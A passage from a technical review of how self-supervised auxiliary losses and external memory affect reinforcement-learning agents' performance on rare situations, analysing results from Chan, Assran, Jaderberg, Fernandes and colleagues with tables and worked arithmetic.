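or about one in 190,000. While the decoder is equally bad at everything, the whisk accounts for the same tiny share of the error. The share grows as the decoder masters the walls and floor. If the error on all other pixels falls to a hundredth of the error on the whisk's pixels, the whisk makes up about one part in 1,900. Even then, a decoder that painted floor where the whisk should be would have almost as low a loss as a perfect one.

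For comparison, the instruction would name the whisk in about one episode in 3,000, since each room has three objects. Reconstruction therefore doesn't give the whisk a larger share of training than the reward does, but it produces a learning signal even when the agent lifts the wrong object or is looking for something else.

An object's name takes up the same share of an instruction however far away the object is. If every instruction has three words, such as "lift a whisk", then "whisk" makes up about one in 9,000 of the words to reconstruct, more than twenty times the object's share of the pixels. A contrastive loss treats the image as a whole, so the size of the whisk matters less directly. But both views of a frame also show the same furniture and wall, so the encoder may be able to match them without representing the whisk.

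Chan and colleagues describe the theoretical case for reconstruction in reinforcement learning as ambiguous, because the learned representations may not match the structure of the environment. For example, two rooms that differ only by a whisk covering a few pixels look nearly the same but may require different actions.

### A hidden preference for equal groups

The link with clustering can also work against rare cases. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that several popular methods are closely related to K-means, a procedure that sorts data points into K groups by minimising

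Σₖ Σ ‖x − μₖ‖²

where μₖ is the average of group k and the inner sum runs over the points x in that group. K-means works well when the groups are about equally large. If one is much larger than another, it may split the large group and put the small one together with part of it. The analysis covers the methods VICReg, SwAV and MSN, and extends to SimCLR under additional assumptions.

In MSN, the preference for equal groups is visible in the loss:

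L = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ⁺, pₙ) − λH(p̄)

The first term is small when two views of an image have the same probabilities of belonging to each group. In the second term, p̄ is the average of these probabilities over the batch, and its entropy H(p̄) is largest when all the groups are equally full. Suppose an encoder with two groups could sort images by whether a lamp is on, which is true half the time, or by whether a whisk is present, which is true 1 percent of the time. The entropy is 0.69 for the lamp and 0.06 for the whisk. If both rules sort the two views of each image consistently, the loss is lower for the lamp.

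Assran and colleagues demonstrated this by placing a handwritten digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The digits followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, so the most common digit was only about three times as frequent as the rarest. With the usual preference for equal groups, the network discarded information about the digit, and images with similar vectors had different digits. When the researchers replaced that preference with one for the digits' true distribution, the network kept the information.

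The effect was smaller on real data. iNaturalist 2018 has about 430,000 photographs of more than 8,000 species, some far more common than others. Replacing the uniform preference with the true class frequencies raised accuracy on these species from 29.1 to 32.1 percent, and a general power law raised it to 30.1 percent. But a preference for skew was harmful when the training data were not skewed. With a network trained on the roughly balanced ImageNet, the power law lowered accuracy on the same species from 41.9 to 22.0 percent.

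Assran and colleagues also tested uneven batches. Every image kept the same overall chance of appearing, but each batch contained images from only a few classes, with eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. ImageNet accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. It fell by less than one point for MAE and data2vec. MAE reconstructs images, while data2vec, like BYOL, has no term that spreads the vectors apart.

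No class was rare overall in that experiment, so it does not measure how well the methods learn rare images. The result may still matter for agents, whose batches consist of long runs of similar frames. In Chan and colleagues' R2D2 agent, for example, a batch holds 32 sequences of 128 steps, or 4,096 frames. That is the size of a standard SimCLR batch, but the frames may come from only a few dozen rooms. Assran and colleagues found that uneven batches led MSN to learn low-level features such as pose and texture instead of object categories. An agent's encoder might similarly learn to distinguish viewing angles and neglect the objects.

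### Which side the newest work supports

Most recent work treats skew as a problem for self-supervision. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) supports this by comparing SimCLR on balanced and skewed subsets of CIFAR. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) agrees with Assran and colleagues about uniform preferences. When a model that links images and text adapts to skewed, unlabelled data, forcing its predictions to be uniform blurs the boundaries of common classes and worsens the bias among easily confused classes.

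Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*. They trained SimCLR on a skewed set of ImageNet photographs and on a balanced set of the same size. Average accuracy over seven recognition tasks was about 31 percent for both, with a difference of only 0.1 points. This supports Liu and colleagues' claim of robustness, though the average could hide worse performance on rare classes.

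Laitenberger and colleagues then looked for images in sparsely filled regions of the encoder's vector space, used an image generator to make variants of them, and continued training. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so filling gaps in what the encoder had seen helped far more than equalising the classes. Some of the gain in their broader comparisons may reflect extra training, because the growing dataset led to about 1.5 times as many updates. With a different network and equal numbers of updates, the gains were 2.0 to 2.8 points. Choosing the most isolated images worked much worse than choosing moderately isolated ones, because the most isolated included damaged images and images the generator could not vary faithfully.

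The older and newer findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues make a relative claim, that skewed data harms self-supervised features less than supervised ones. The newer theory and the medical-image experiments concern the absolute harm to rare classes.

### From photographs to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification, where researchers train the features on skewed data and then fit a classifier to balanced data. An agent's policy head instead learns from the same skewed experience as its encoder, so even if the encoder separates whisks from ladles, the head may have received too few rewards to learn which one the word "whisk" refers to. Reconstructing the image and the instruction requires the agent to represent both, but the loss doesn't require it to connect the word with the right object.

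Liu and colleagues' explanation also requires rare things to share features with common ones. The Gridworld's objects meet this condition fairly well, since each combines one of 15 shapes with one of 15 colours, and an encoder could learn most of these shapes and colours from common objects. But on a rare map the agent mainly lacks the route to the target, and recognising the target more reliably helps it find that route only if it has also learned to search.

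Finally, the auxiliary loss must help, or at least not hinder, a network that is also learning to act. Unlike a classifier's fixed set of photographs, an agent's observations change as its policy changes, and the two losses may pull the shared weights in different directions. Chan and colleagues suggest that self-supervised methods may need careful tuning for each environment and task. This is difficult when, as in their experiments, the only guide is a training score that rare cases barely affect.

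## How much have self-supervised losses improved rare-case performance in agents?

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, training agents to reconstruct what they observe raised rare-case scores by five to nine points in the Playroom and the Gridworld, and by at most three points in the Labyrinth. Part of the gain probably reflects better learning in general, and some of it may be chance, since there were only three runs per agent. Other studies of auxiliary losses in agents report large gains in some tasks and harm in others, but hardly any measure performance in rare situations separately.

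### An early loss that over-sampled rewards

One of the first auxiliary losses for deep reinforcement learning corrected for the rarity of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent with three auxiliary tasks. In one of them, reward prediction, the network receives three consecutive images and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Most steps in most environments bring no reward, so ordinary experience would give the network few examples of what precedes a reward. UNREAL therefore sorts its latest 2,000 steps into rewarding and unrewarding ones and samples equally from both groups. If one step in 200 brings a reward, rewarding sequences are a hundred times as common in this task as in ordinary play.

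Such a lopsided sample would normally make an agent expect rewards far too often. UNREAL avoids this because it never uses the reward predictions to choose actions. These predictions only train the image encoder, which the policy shares, while the policy and value estimates learn from experience in its natural proportions.

The second task, pixel control, teaches the network which actions would most change each of 400 small squares of the image. The third gives the value estimate extra training on stored experience. The agent minimises

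L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_PC + λ_RP L_RP

where L_A3C is the loss of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, A3C, and the other terms belong to value replay (VR), pixel control (PC, summed over the squares) and reward prediction (RP). Jaderberg and colleagues set the weights for value replay and reward prediction to 1, and tried values between 0.01 and 0.1 for pixel control in first-person tasks.

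On 13 tasks from the platform that DeepMind later released as DM-Lab, UNREAL's best three runs averaged 87 percent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 percent for the same agent without auxiliary tasks. UNREAL needed about a tenth of the experience to match the plain agent's best score. All three auxiliary tasks contributed, so reward prediction doesn't account for the whole gain.

Over-sampling rewards is also different from over-sampling rare situations. In the lifting task, a success earns one reward whether the object is common or rare. If object k is the target in a share pₖ of episodes and the agent succeeds with probability Jₖ, then the object's share of the rewarding examples is

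pₖJₖ / Σ pⱼJⱼ.

The agent fails more often on rare objects, so they would make up an even smaller share of the rewarding examples than of the episodes. UNREAL's replay buffer also holds only 2,000 steps, which would cover 20 episodes of 100 steps each, so a success with a rare object would soon drop out.

### How reconstruction reaches the agent's weights

UNREAL's reward predictor takes its input directly from the encoder, whereas Chan and colleagues attach their reconstruction loss later in the network, at the memory core's state hₜ. One decoder, a deconvolutional network that expands a short vector into a picture, predicts the current image from hₜ. Another decoder, a small LSTM, predicts the instruction word by word. The gradient of the prediction error passes back through the decoders into the memory core, where it adds to the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss. *Loss is its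 own Reward* (2016) argued that such losses also let an agent learn from unrewarded experience. The decoders don't choose actions, so they can help only by improving weights that the policy also uses. *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020) uses a similar design, in which extra modules read the agent's recurrent state and learn to predict, for instance, the actions taken between two images.

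Chan and colleagues took their loss from *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020), which gave reconstruction a weight of 1.0, the value loss 0.5 and the policy loss 0.1. In that study, the agent visited three objects and read a made-up name for each, such as "dax". The objects then moved, and the agent had to lift the one named in the instruction. The names changed in every episode, so the agent had to learn them within the episode. It succeeded with the reconstruction loss and failed without it.

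After a billion training steps without a reconstruction loss, agents with four kinds of memory all scored between 0.32 and 0.34, no better than guessing. With the loss, an LSTM reached 0.61 and a conventional external memory 0.64, though both varied widely between runs. A gated transformer reached 0.98, as did a new external memory that looks up stored images by the words that accompanied them. Reward alone probably fails because being rewarded for lifting the right object teaches the agent little about names until its network has begun to represent and store them.

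Reconstruction has less room to improve performance in Chan and colleagues' lifting task, where a word always means the same object and the plain agent learns the common words almost perfectly from reward. Hill and colleagues also found that an agent trained on 20 objects did almost as well with objects it had never seen. But their agent received each object's name during the episode, which does not happen in the lifting task.

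### What reconstruction did for rare cases

The table shows scores for the IMPALA agents in Chan and colleagues' study, all with an LSTM memory core. Each entry gives the score on rare evaluation, with the score on uniform evaluation in brackets. The Gridworld has no instructions to reconstruct.

| Environment | No auxiliary loss | Image reconstruction | Image and language reconstruction | BYOL |
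|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.59 (0.65) | 0.62 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.53 (0.55) |
| Playroom, putting | 0.49 (0.62) | 0.55 (0.67) | 0.58 (0.68) | 0.50 (0.62) |
| Gridworld | 0.24 (0.69) | 0.29 (0.80) | – | 0.03 (0.31) |
| Labyrinth, forward | 0.32 (0.31) | 0.35 (0.36) | 0.34 (0.37) | 0.27 (0.29) |
| Labyrinth, reversed | 0.35 (0.31) | 0.34 (0.31) | 0.36 (0.30) | 0.07 (0.05) |

Reconstructing both the image and the instruction raised success on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66 in lifting (a relative gain of 12 percent) and from 0.49 to 0.58 in putting (18 percent). Chan and colleagues attribute the gains about equally to image and language reconstruction, though they did not test language reconstruction alone. In the Gridworld, image reconstruction raised the rare score from 0.24 to 0.29, which they report as a 20 percent gain.

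Suppose that in the lifting task the agent always succeeds with objects it knows and otherwise picks one of the three objects at random. A score of 0.59 then means that it knows about 3.9 of the ten rarest objects, and a score of 0.66 means that it knows about 4.9, so reconstruction has taught it about one more object. In the Gridworld, where rare evaluation covers 16 pairs of map and goal, the gain is less than one pair.

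### Is the gain specific to rare cases?

If reconstruction made the agent better at everything, its scores on common cases would rise too. The next table shows how reconstruction changed the scores. The agents reconstructed both image and language, except in the Gridworld, where they reconstructed only the image. For the putting task, the training column covers the frequent objects.

| Environment | Training distribution | Uniform evaluation | Rare evaluation |
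|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.00 | −0.01 (−1%) | +0.07 (+12%) |
| Playroom, putting | −0.01 | +0.06 (+10%) | +0.09 (+18%) |
| Gridworld | +0.14 | +0.11 (+16%) | +0.05 (+20%) |
| Labyrinth, forward | +0.03 | +0.06 (+19%) | +0.02 (+6%) |
| Labyrinth, reversed | 0.00 | −0.01 (−3%) | +0.01 (+3%) |

The evidence of a special benefit for rare cases is weakest in the Gridworld. The rare score rose by 0.05, less than half the rise under uniform evaluation, and its percentage gain was larger only because it started lower. The agent learned about 44 more of the 400 map-goal pairs. If these had been spread evenly, nearly two would have been among the rarest 16.

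The agent's training score, which rare pairs hardly affect, also rose from 0.85 to 0.99, so reconstruction must have helped it finish learning fairly common routes. A plain agent might also have finished learning them with more training or better settings. Faster learning in general could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the Gridworld gain.

On the putting task, the agent already handled the ten frequent objects almost perfectly, so its uniform score could rise only through the other forty. If the frequent objects contributed nothing, a rise of 0.06 over all fifty objects means about 0.075 over those forty. That is close to the 0.09 rise on the ten rarest, so there is little sign that the rarest objects benefited more than the rest of the forty. Reconstruction seems to have helped the agent apply a familiar skill, putting, to objects it had only practised lifting.

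Lifting gives the best evidence that reconstruction helps rare cases specifically, because the rare score rose by 0.07 while the uniform score hardly changed. But the result is odd because, with reconstruction, the agent did slightly better on the ten rarest objects (0.66) than on all fifty (0.64), although it had seen most of the others more often and could sometimes find an unfamiliar object by elimination. The rarest ten may look distinctive, or the rare score may be high by chance.

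### How much could be chance?

For the Playroom and the Gridworld, the reported deviation is the distance from the middle run to the nearer of the other two, which can be used to check how far different agents' runs overlap. In the Gridworld, the middle run with reconstruction scored 0.29, with a deviation of 0.07. One of the three runs therefore scored 0.22 or less, which is below the plain agent's middle run.

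The Playroom results are somewhat firmer. In lifting, the plain agent's best run scored at least 0.61, and the worst run with both reconstruction losses scored at most 0.62. In putting, the figures are 0.53 and 0.54. The published numbers don't give the third run, so the two sets of runs could be almost completely separate or overlap a good deal. Image reconstruction alone was less reliable, with a deviation of 0.10 in putting.

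No single comparison is convincing, but the direction is fairly consistent. Chan and colleagues also added reconstruction to their transformer agent, giving ten comparisons, five for each memory core. The rare score rose in nine of them. If each comparison were a coin toss, nine or more would rise only about 1 percent of the time. The uniform score rose in just six of the ten, which is some evidence that reconstruction especially helps rare cases, although two of the nine rare-score rises were only 0.01.

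This supports Chan and colleagues' modest claim of "moderate signs" that self-supervised learning could help in rare situations. Fernandes and colleagues later tested visual reconstruction again in their smaller environments.

### Why the Labyrinth gained so little

Chan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction helped less in the Labyrinth because telling objects apart matters less there than in the Playroom and the Gridworld. That may explain the results in the forward order, in which the six rarest tasks are about exploring. The average for those six tasks rose by only 0.02, while the average for the other 24 rose by about 0.07.

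The explanation fits the reversed order less well. Three of the six tasks that are rare in that order depend on objects: collecting good ones, choosing one that doesn't match, and choosing one that fits a description. Yet image reconstruction lowered the average rare score by 0.01, and adding language left it only 0.01 above the plain agent's.

Earlier experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues suggest another reason. They added image reconstruction to A3C on three maze tasks and chose new settings for each. The agent learned faster at first but finished with lower scores than it did without the loss. Predicting how the image would change worked better than reconstructing it, and learning to control the change worked best. The researchers hypothesize that reconstruction focuses too much on irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. The walls and floors in their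 environment also shimmer and pulse.

Later work on distracting backgrounds supports this. According to *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024), image reconstruction works well when there is little distraction, but when scenery moves behind the task, it pushes the encoder to keep everything in the image, even irrelevant details. The paper instead reconstructs only the relevant parts, which it selects with segmentation masks. Using this method for rare cases would require someone to know in advance that the whisk matters. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) finds that the most harmful distractions are complex but predictable, such as a dancer's own shadow, because a network can learn to predict them and wastes capacity doing so. Random noise causes less trouble. For similar reasons, *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) drops reconstruction and predicts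 a compact representation of the next image instead.

The Gridworld has flat coloured squares and no moving background, so it contains little irrelevant detail for the agent to reconstruct. The gains from reconstruction may not carry over to a cluttered street.

### Why BYOL failed

In the Gridworld, adding BYOL, which predicts the network's own representations instead of pixels, reduced the rare score from 0.24 to 0.03 and the training score from 0.85 to 0.75. In the reversed Labyrinth, the BYOL agent scored 0.05 even on its training distribution, about the same as the agent with no memory. In lifting, the BYOL agent still scored 0.999 in training but dropped from 0.59 to 0.53 on rare objects, so rare-case performance can get worse even when the training score stays high.

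Chan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. For simplicity, they did not require the representations to be consistent over time, and they did not tune the image alterations that produce the different views. Losses designed for agents usually include the time element. In latent self-prediction, as *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it, the network minimises

‖f(φ(xₜ, aₜ)) − φ(xₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)‖²

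where φ encodes an observation x and an action a, and f predicts the next encoding from the current one.

Self-predictive losses seem to work better when they include the agent's action. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added several BYOL-style losses to V-MPO agents in four small gridworld tasks, with ten runs each. The version that used the action did best in three tasks and tied in the fourth with a version that ignored it. An agent that turns left sees something different from one that turns right, so a network that isn't given the action can predict only a blend of the two. Chan and colleagues' failure is therefore weak evidence against self-prediction in general.

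Self-prediction may still help less than reconstruction on rare cases, because its target comes from the network itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that agents often use self-prediction when rewards are sparse, but that it draws no extra information from the environment. If the encoder gives a whisk and a ladle the same vector, the target for the whisk will not reveal the mistake, whereas the pixels of a real image would.

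A second loss can prevent such mergers. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) studies networks that predict their own next representation and also learn some other function of the observation, such as the reward. For deterministic environments, the paper proves that joint training gives different representations to observations that differ in ways that matter for the two losses. This is reassuring for common situations, but a network can bring both losses close to zero on average while still confusing two objects that rarely appear in training.

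### Do auxiliary losses help agents in general?

*Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) offers perhaps the most negative evidence. It compared agents trained with self-supervised losses against agents that learned only from augmented images, meaning images that had been randomly cropped or shifted. On six simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, 11 of 19 methods with a self-supervised loss failed to improve on a baseline that used augmentation alone. Some did worse than an agent with no augmentation. An automated search for the best mixture of losses produced only one agent that slightly beat one of the two strongest augmentation methods, and none that beat the other.

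The rankings differed in other environments. On seven Atari games, augmentation made the agent worse, and reconstruction was the only loss that clearly improved it. BYOL did better than a contrastive loss on these games. In a target-reaching task on a real robot arm, agents learned nothing useful without augmentation, and augmentation alone beat both self-supervised methods tested. Li and colleagues conclude that no loss or augmentation works best in every environment.

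The rare-case evidence also has a gap, because Chan and colleagues did not test an agent that learned from augmented images without an auxiliary loss. Cropping and shifting a few pictures of a rare object, such as a whisk, might produce part of the gain with less computation.

Whether an auxiliary loss helps also depends on the kind of input. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) analysed many candidate losses and found that reconstructing the state in the network's internal representation helped with images but hurt when the agent received a short list of numbers, such as joint angles. With such lists, even popular losses like reward prediction could do serious harm. The benefit of reconstruction in the Playroom and the Gridworld, where agents see images, fits this pattern.

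Assessments of reward prediction have been mixed since UNREAL. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as most useful when rewards are not sparse, so it may help less with rare cases. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), cooperating agents gained less from predicting rewards than from predicting one another's movements. The paper attributes this to the value estimate already containing most of the information that reward prediction could add. Together, its auxiliary tasks improved performance by 16 percent on average and made training only about 8 percent slower.

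The effects of self-prediction are still hard to predict. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* examines several components and finds that the effect of the auxiliary loss varied most between environments. In some, the agent could not learn without the loss, and in others the loss did harm. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the value network retain information when the reward provides little. If so, it might also help with rare objects, for which informative rewards are scarce, but the paper does not test this.

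*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains the agent to predict its own future representations, the next image and its short-term rewards, weighting each loss separately. It places a small extra network between the shared representation and the self-prediction loss, so that this loss constrains the shared part less directly. Predicting the next image gives the network a target it doesn't produce itself, which self-prediction lacks.

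Each extra loss adds a weight to tune, which is a particular problem for rare cases because the training score is a poor guide to performance on them. Jaderberg et al. and Li et al., by contrast, could choose settings using the score they wanted to improve.

Only two of these studies, by Chan and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues, report separate scores for situations that were rare in training. Hill and colleagues tested agents on new objects, but in episodes that supplied the objects' names. The other studies report average performance over tasks or games, which a self-supervised loss could raise by improving performance only in common situations.

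## Does combining external memory with a self-supervised loss help?

An external memory holds a limited number of experiences, and the usual rules for choosing which to keep do not account for rarity. Fernandes and colleagues' method, momentum-boosted episodic memory, trains the encoder with a self-supervised contrastive loss and also uses that loss to guess which recent states are rare, so that the memory can keep them. The full method had the best rare-case score in every environment they tried, but memory alone accounted for more than half of that gain in three of their four tests. The rare-case scores also depend on so few situations that learning one more route can raise a score by 25 points.

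### How the method works

The method adds two stores to an IMPALA agent with an LSTM. The first, the familiarity buffer, holds recent states. IMPALA's actors send experience to the learner in 32-step stretches, and the buffer takes two states from each, 16 steps apart. For each state it keeps the image, the encoder's vector p, the LSTM state h and a search key k. In the Gridworld, it holds up to 1,024 states.

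Contrastive training begins once the buffer is full. The program copies each image, then adds faint noise to the copy and blacks out a rectangle at a random position. The image and its copy are the two matching views in the contrastive loss, which the program adds to IMPALA's own loss with a weight of 0.5. Fernandes (2024), in *Investigating Building Blocks of Cognition in Realistic Reinforcement Learning Environments*, explains that the alterations leave colours unchanged because the agent might confuse the image with one from a different trial if every object changed colour. The black rectangle carries a similar risk, because when it covers the picture of the target, the loss trains the encoder to ignore the target.

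The program also keeps a running average of each state's contrastive loss. This idea comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization*, who applied it to photographs. Networks tend to learn common kinds of image first, so an image whose loss stays high may belong to a rare kind. If ℓᵢ(t) is the loss of state i at update t, the running average, or momentum loss, is

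aᵢ(t) = β aᵢ(t − 1) + (1 − β) ℓᵢ(t)

with β = 0.97. The program rescales these averages to lie between 0 and 1:

Mᵢ = ½ [ (aᵢ − ā) / maxⱼ |aⱼ − ā| + 1 ]

Here ā is the mean over the buffer. The program treats the states with the highest M as the rarest.

Suppose a state's running average was 2.03 and its latest loss is 1.03. The new average is 0.97 × 2.03 + 0.03 × 1.03 = 2.00, so one low loss hardly changes it. If the buffer's other three states have averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the mean is 0.9 and the largest distance from it is 1.1. The first state then gets M = 1, and the others get 0.27, 0.32 and 0.41.

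Every eight updates, the program copies the states with the highest M into the second store, the external memory, which carries over from one episode to the next. To read from it, the agent forms a key from its current observation and LSTM state,

kₜ = W[pₜ, hₜ₋₁] + b

where the brackets join two vectors end to end and training sets W and b. It finds the K stored states with the nearest keys and averages their LSTM states:

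wᵢ = 1 / (‖kₜ − kᵢ‖² + 0.001)

mₜ = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The result, mₜ, goes into the LSTM together with the current observation.

For example, suppose K = 2 and the stored keys are at squared distances of 0.009 and 0.099, which give weights of 100 and 10. If one entry of the LSTM state is 0.8 in the nearer memory and −0.3 in the other, the agent reads (80 − 3)/110 = 0.70. In the Gridworld, K is 16. If the other 14 neighbours were at a squared distance of 0.199 and had a zero in that entry, each would have a weight of 5, and the reading would fall to 77/180 = 0.43.

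The read formula recomputes every stored key with the current W and b, which partly solves the problem of outdated keys because pᵢ and hᵢ still come from an older version of the network. A harder problem is that mₜ doesn't record which action succeeded. In episodic control, a stored value can change the agent's choice immediately, but this network must first learn how to use a returned LSTM state, and it learns that slowly, mostly from common situations.

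### What the agents scored

Fernandes and colleagues compared the full method with four simpler agents. The first is plain IMPALA, and the second is IMPALA with image reconstruction. The third has the external memory but no contrastive loss or familiarity buffer. The fourth has all three but copies randomly chosen states into the memory. The table gives percentage scores on rare evaluation, with uniform evaluation in brackets.

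| Agent | Gridworld | 3DWorld | Labyrinth, forward | Labyrinth, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 0.0 (41.1) | 33.3 (65.6) | 5.0 (27.9) | 4.1 (21.3) |
| With reconstruction | 0.0 (45.9) | 37.1 (68.6) | 8.7 (31.2) | 9.6 (25.2) |
| With memory | 25.0 (51.2) | 42.6 (74.3) | 23.1 (45.3) | 16.7 (38.6) |
| With memory and contrastive loss | 25.1 (52.3) | 43.0 (74.4) | 27.5 (49.3) | 18.8 (39.0) |
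| Full method | 25.2 (66.3) | 55.6 (80.1) | 32.2 (54.2) | 25.3 (47.1) |

Reconstruction raised rare scores by at most 5.5 points, similar to the small gains that Chan and colleagues found. The other agents form a sequence in which each adds one component, so the difference between consecutive agents' scores shows how much each component contributed. The next table gives the change in the rare score in points, with the change in the uniform score in brackets.

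| Environment | Adding memory | Adding the contrastive loss | Choosing high-loss states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | +25.0 (+10.1) | +0.1 (+1.1) | +0.1 (+14.0) |
| 3DWorld | +9.3 (+8.7) | +0.4 (+0.1) | +12.6 (+5.7) |
| Labyrinth, forward | +18.1 (+17.4) | +4.4 (+4.0) | +4.7 (+4.9) |
| Labyrinth, reversed | +12.6 (+17.3) | +2.1 (+0.4) | +6.5 (+8.1) |

Training the encoder with the contrastive loss helped little. The loss seems to have been more useful for choosing what to store in memory, though in the Gridworld this improved only the uniform score. No agent had the contrastive loss without the memory, so the effect of the loss alone is unknown.

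The plain memory is also a weaker comparison than it might appear. According to Fernandes, it follows an earlier agent design but leaves out that design's contrastive, predictive self-supervised loss. The experiments therefore don't show whether choosing states by their loss works better than the earlier design's combination of memory and self-supervision.

### What the rare scores measure

This smaller Gridworld has only four rare pairs of map and goal, so a rare score of 25 percent amounts to one learned pair. All three agents with memory scored within 0.2 points of that. Choosing high-loss states raised the uniform score from 52.3 to 66.3, or about 14 more of the 100 pairs, but didn't change the rare score. Fernandes and colleagues describe most of these new successes as medium-rare.

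The size of the familiarity buffer may explain this. The buffer holds 1,024 states, one for every 16 steps, so it covers about 16,000 steps. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so this is about 160 episodes if they all run to the limit, or about 800 if they average 20 steps. One of the four rare pairs comes up about once in 4,800 episodes. The buffer therefore has only about a 3 percent chance of containing a state from a rare pair with long episodes, and about 16 percent with short ones. The rest of the time, the program picks the "rarest" states from a buffer with no truly rare ones.

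By the same arithmetic, the plain memory probably didn't help by recalling rare episodes, because it keeps only recent states. But it could have helped by recalling the maps. The two rarest maps make up 1.4 percent of episodes, so a memory covering 160 episodes would usually include one or two that paired one of these maps with a more common goal. What the agent saw then might help it find a rare goal on the same map, much as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments on latent learning.

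Memory may also have helped by speeding up learning. If plain IMPALA had learned only the 41 most common pairs, its uniform score would have been the same, but it would have succeeded in about 98 percent of training episodes. It actually succeeded in 88.3 percent, so after 40 million steps it was still failing on some fairly common pairs. The full method reached 98.5 percent, and its training score also rose fastest early on. Pritzel and colleagues' episodic memory agent had a similar early lead on Atari games, but an agent with prioritised replay later overtook it. It is unknown whether plain IMPALA would catch up in the Gridworld.

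The best evidence for choosing states by their loss comes from the 3DWorld, where this raised the rare score from 43.0 with random choice to 55.6. These figures are medians of three runs, so at least two runs of the full method scored 55.6 or more, and at least two with random choice scored 43.0 or less. But the rare set is even smaller than in the Gridworld. A fifth of five objects is one object, and a fifth of seven maps is 1.4 maps, so rare evaluation must cover only one or two object-map pairs. The image also shows the number of the current map, which should make it easier to retrieve memories from that map. A robot entering a rarely visited building would not normally have such a label.

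In the Labyrinth, the rare score probably comes from a single task, the rarest of six. Fernandes and colleagues used a steeper skew than the original (α = 2 instead of 1), but the rarest task still makes up 1.9 percent of episodes. The memory is also twice as large here, so it would usually contain states from that task. This may be why plain memory helped so much, and it makes the Labyrinth a fairly easy test of remembering rare events. In the forward order, the full method raised the training score by only 8 points but the uniform and rare scores by 26 and 27, so most of the improvement was on infrequent tasks.

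The five agents rank in the same order in every environment and on all three measures, apart from a tie at zero. This consistency suggests the components help. It is also surprising, because each agent was run only three times and some neighbouring scores differ by less than a point, while the reported deviations are as large as 13 points.

### How much the settings matter

Fernandes and colleagues also varied four settings in the Gridworld, one at a time. The base version copies 16 states into the memory every 8 updates, reads 16 neighbours, and saves every 16th step. The last column of the table, calculated from the listed memory size of 1,024, shows how many updates pass before new entries have replaced the whole memory.

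| Change from the base version | Uniform | Rare | Updates to replace the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 49.9 | 512 |
| Copy 8 states | 81.1 | 24.9 | 1,024 |
| Copy 32 states | 76.0 | 0 | 256 |
| Copy 64 states | 77.9 | 0 | 128 |
| Copy 128 states | 69.8 | 0 | 64 |
| Copy every 4 updates | 79.9 | 25.0 | 256 |
| Copy every 16 updates | 82.0 | 49.9 | 1,024 |
| Copy every 32 updates | 76.9 | 74.8 | 2,048 |
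| Read 2 neighbours | 79.0 | 0 | 512 |
| Read 8 neighbours | 67.6 | 0 | 512 |
| Read 32 neighbours | 74.9 | 24.9 | 512 |
| Save every 2nd step | 78.4 | 24.8 | 512 |
| Save every 8th step | 79.1 | 24.9 | 512 |
| Save every 32nd step | 77.7 | 25.2 | 512 |

The rare scores are all 0, 25, 50 or 75, rising by 25 for each pair learned. There are no error margins, so each row is probably a single run. Luck could produce this spread even if the settings had no effect. Across the 14 versions, the agents learned 23 percent of the rare pairs. If every pair had a 23 percent chance of being learned in each run, about five runs would score 0, six would score 25, three would score 50, and at most one would score 75. The actual counts are five, six, two and one.

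In the rows that change how many states the program copies, or how often, the rare score tends to rise with the time that entries stay in memory. The two versions with the fastest turnover both scored 0, and the version with the slowest turnover had the highest rare score of all. This would make sense if keeping rare experiences longer helps. But rare scores also range from 0 to 49.9 among the rows that all take 512 updates, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

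The main results are hard to reconcile with these experiments. All 14 versions beat the full method's uniform score of 66.3 in the main results, and the base version's rare score is twice the full method's. The settings listed for the main Gridworld experiment match the base version except that the program copies 512 states at a time instead of 16. The uniform score falls as the number copied rises from 16 to 128, so 66.3 would be a plausible result for 512. If the listed value is correct, the method may be capable of better results than the main comparison shows.

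With a value of 512, the method would also hardly prioritise anything, because the program would copy half of the familiarity buffer each time. It would replace the whole memory every 16 updates. Copying 16 states is more selective and keeps each state 32 times as long. Comparing 16 high-loss states with 16 random ones would separate these two effects, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

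### Does a high loss mark a rare state?

Zhou and colleagues checked this for photographs. They trained SimCLR on a skewed version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 500 images and the rarest had 5. They then used class labels that the network had not seen to identify the classes of the 10% of images with the highest loss. Ranking images by the running average of their loss picked out more from the less common classes than ranking by the latest loss alone, except early in training, when the running average was unreliable.

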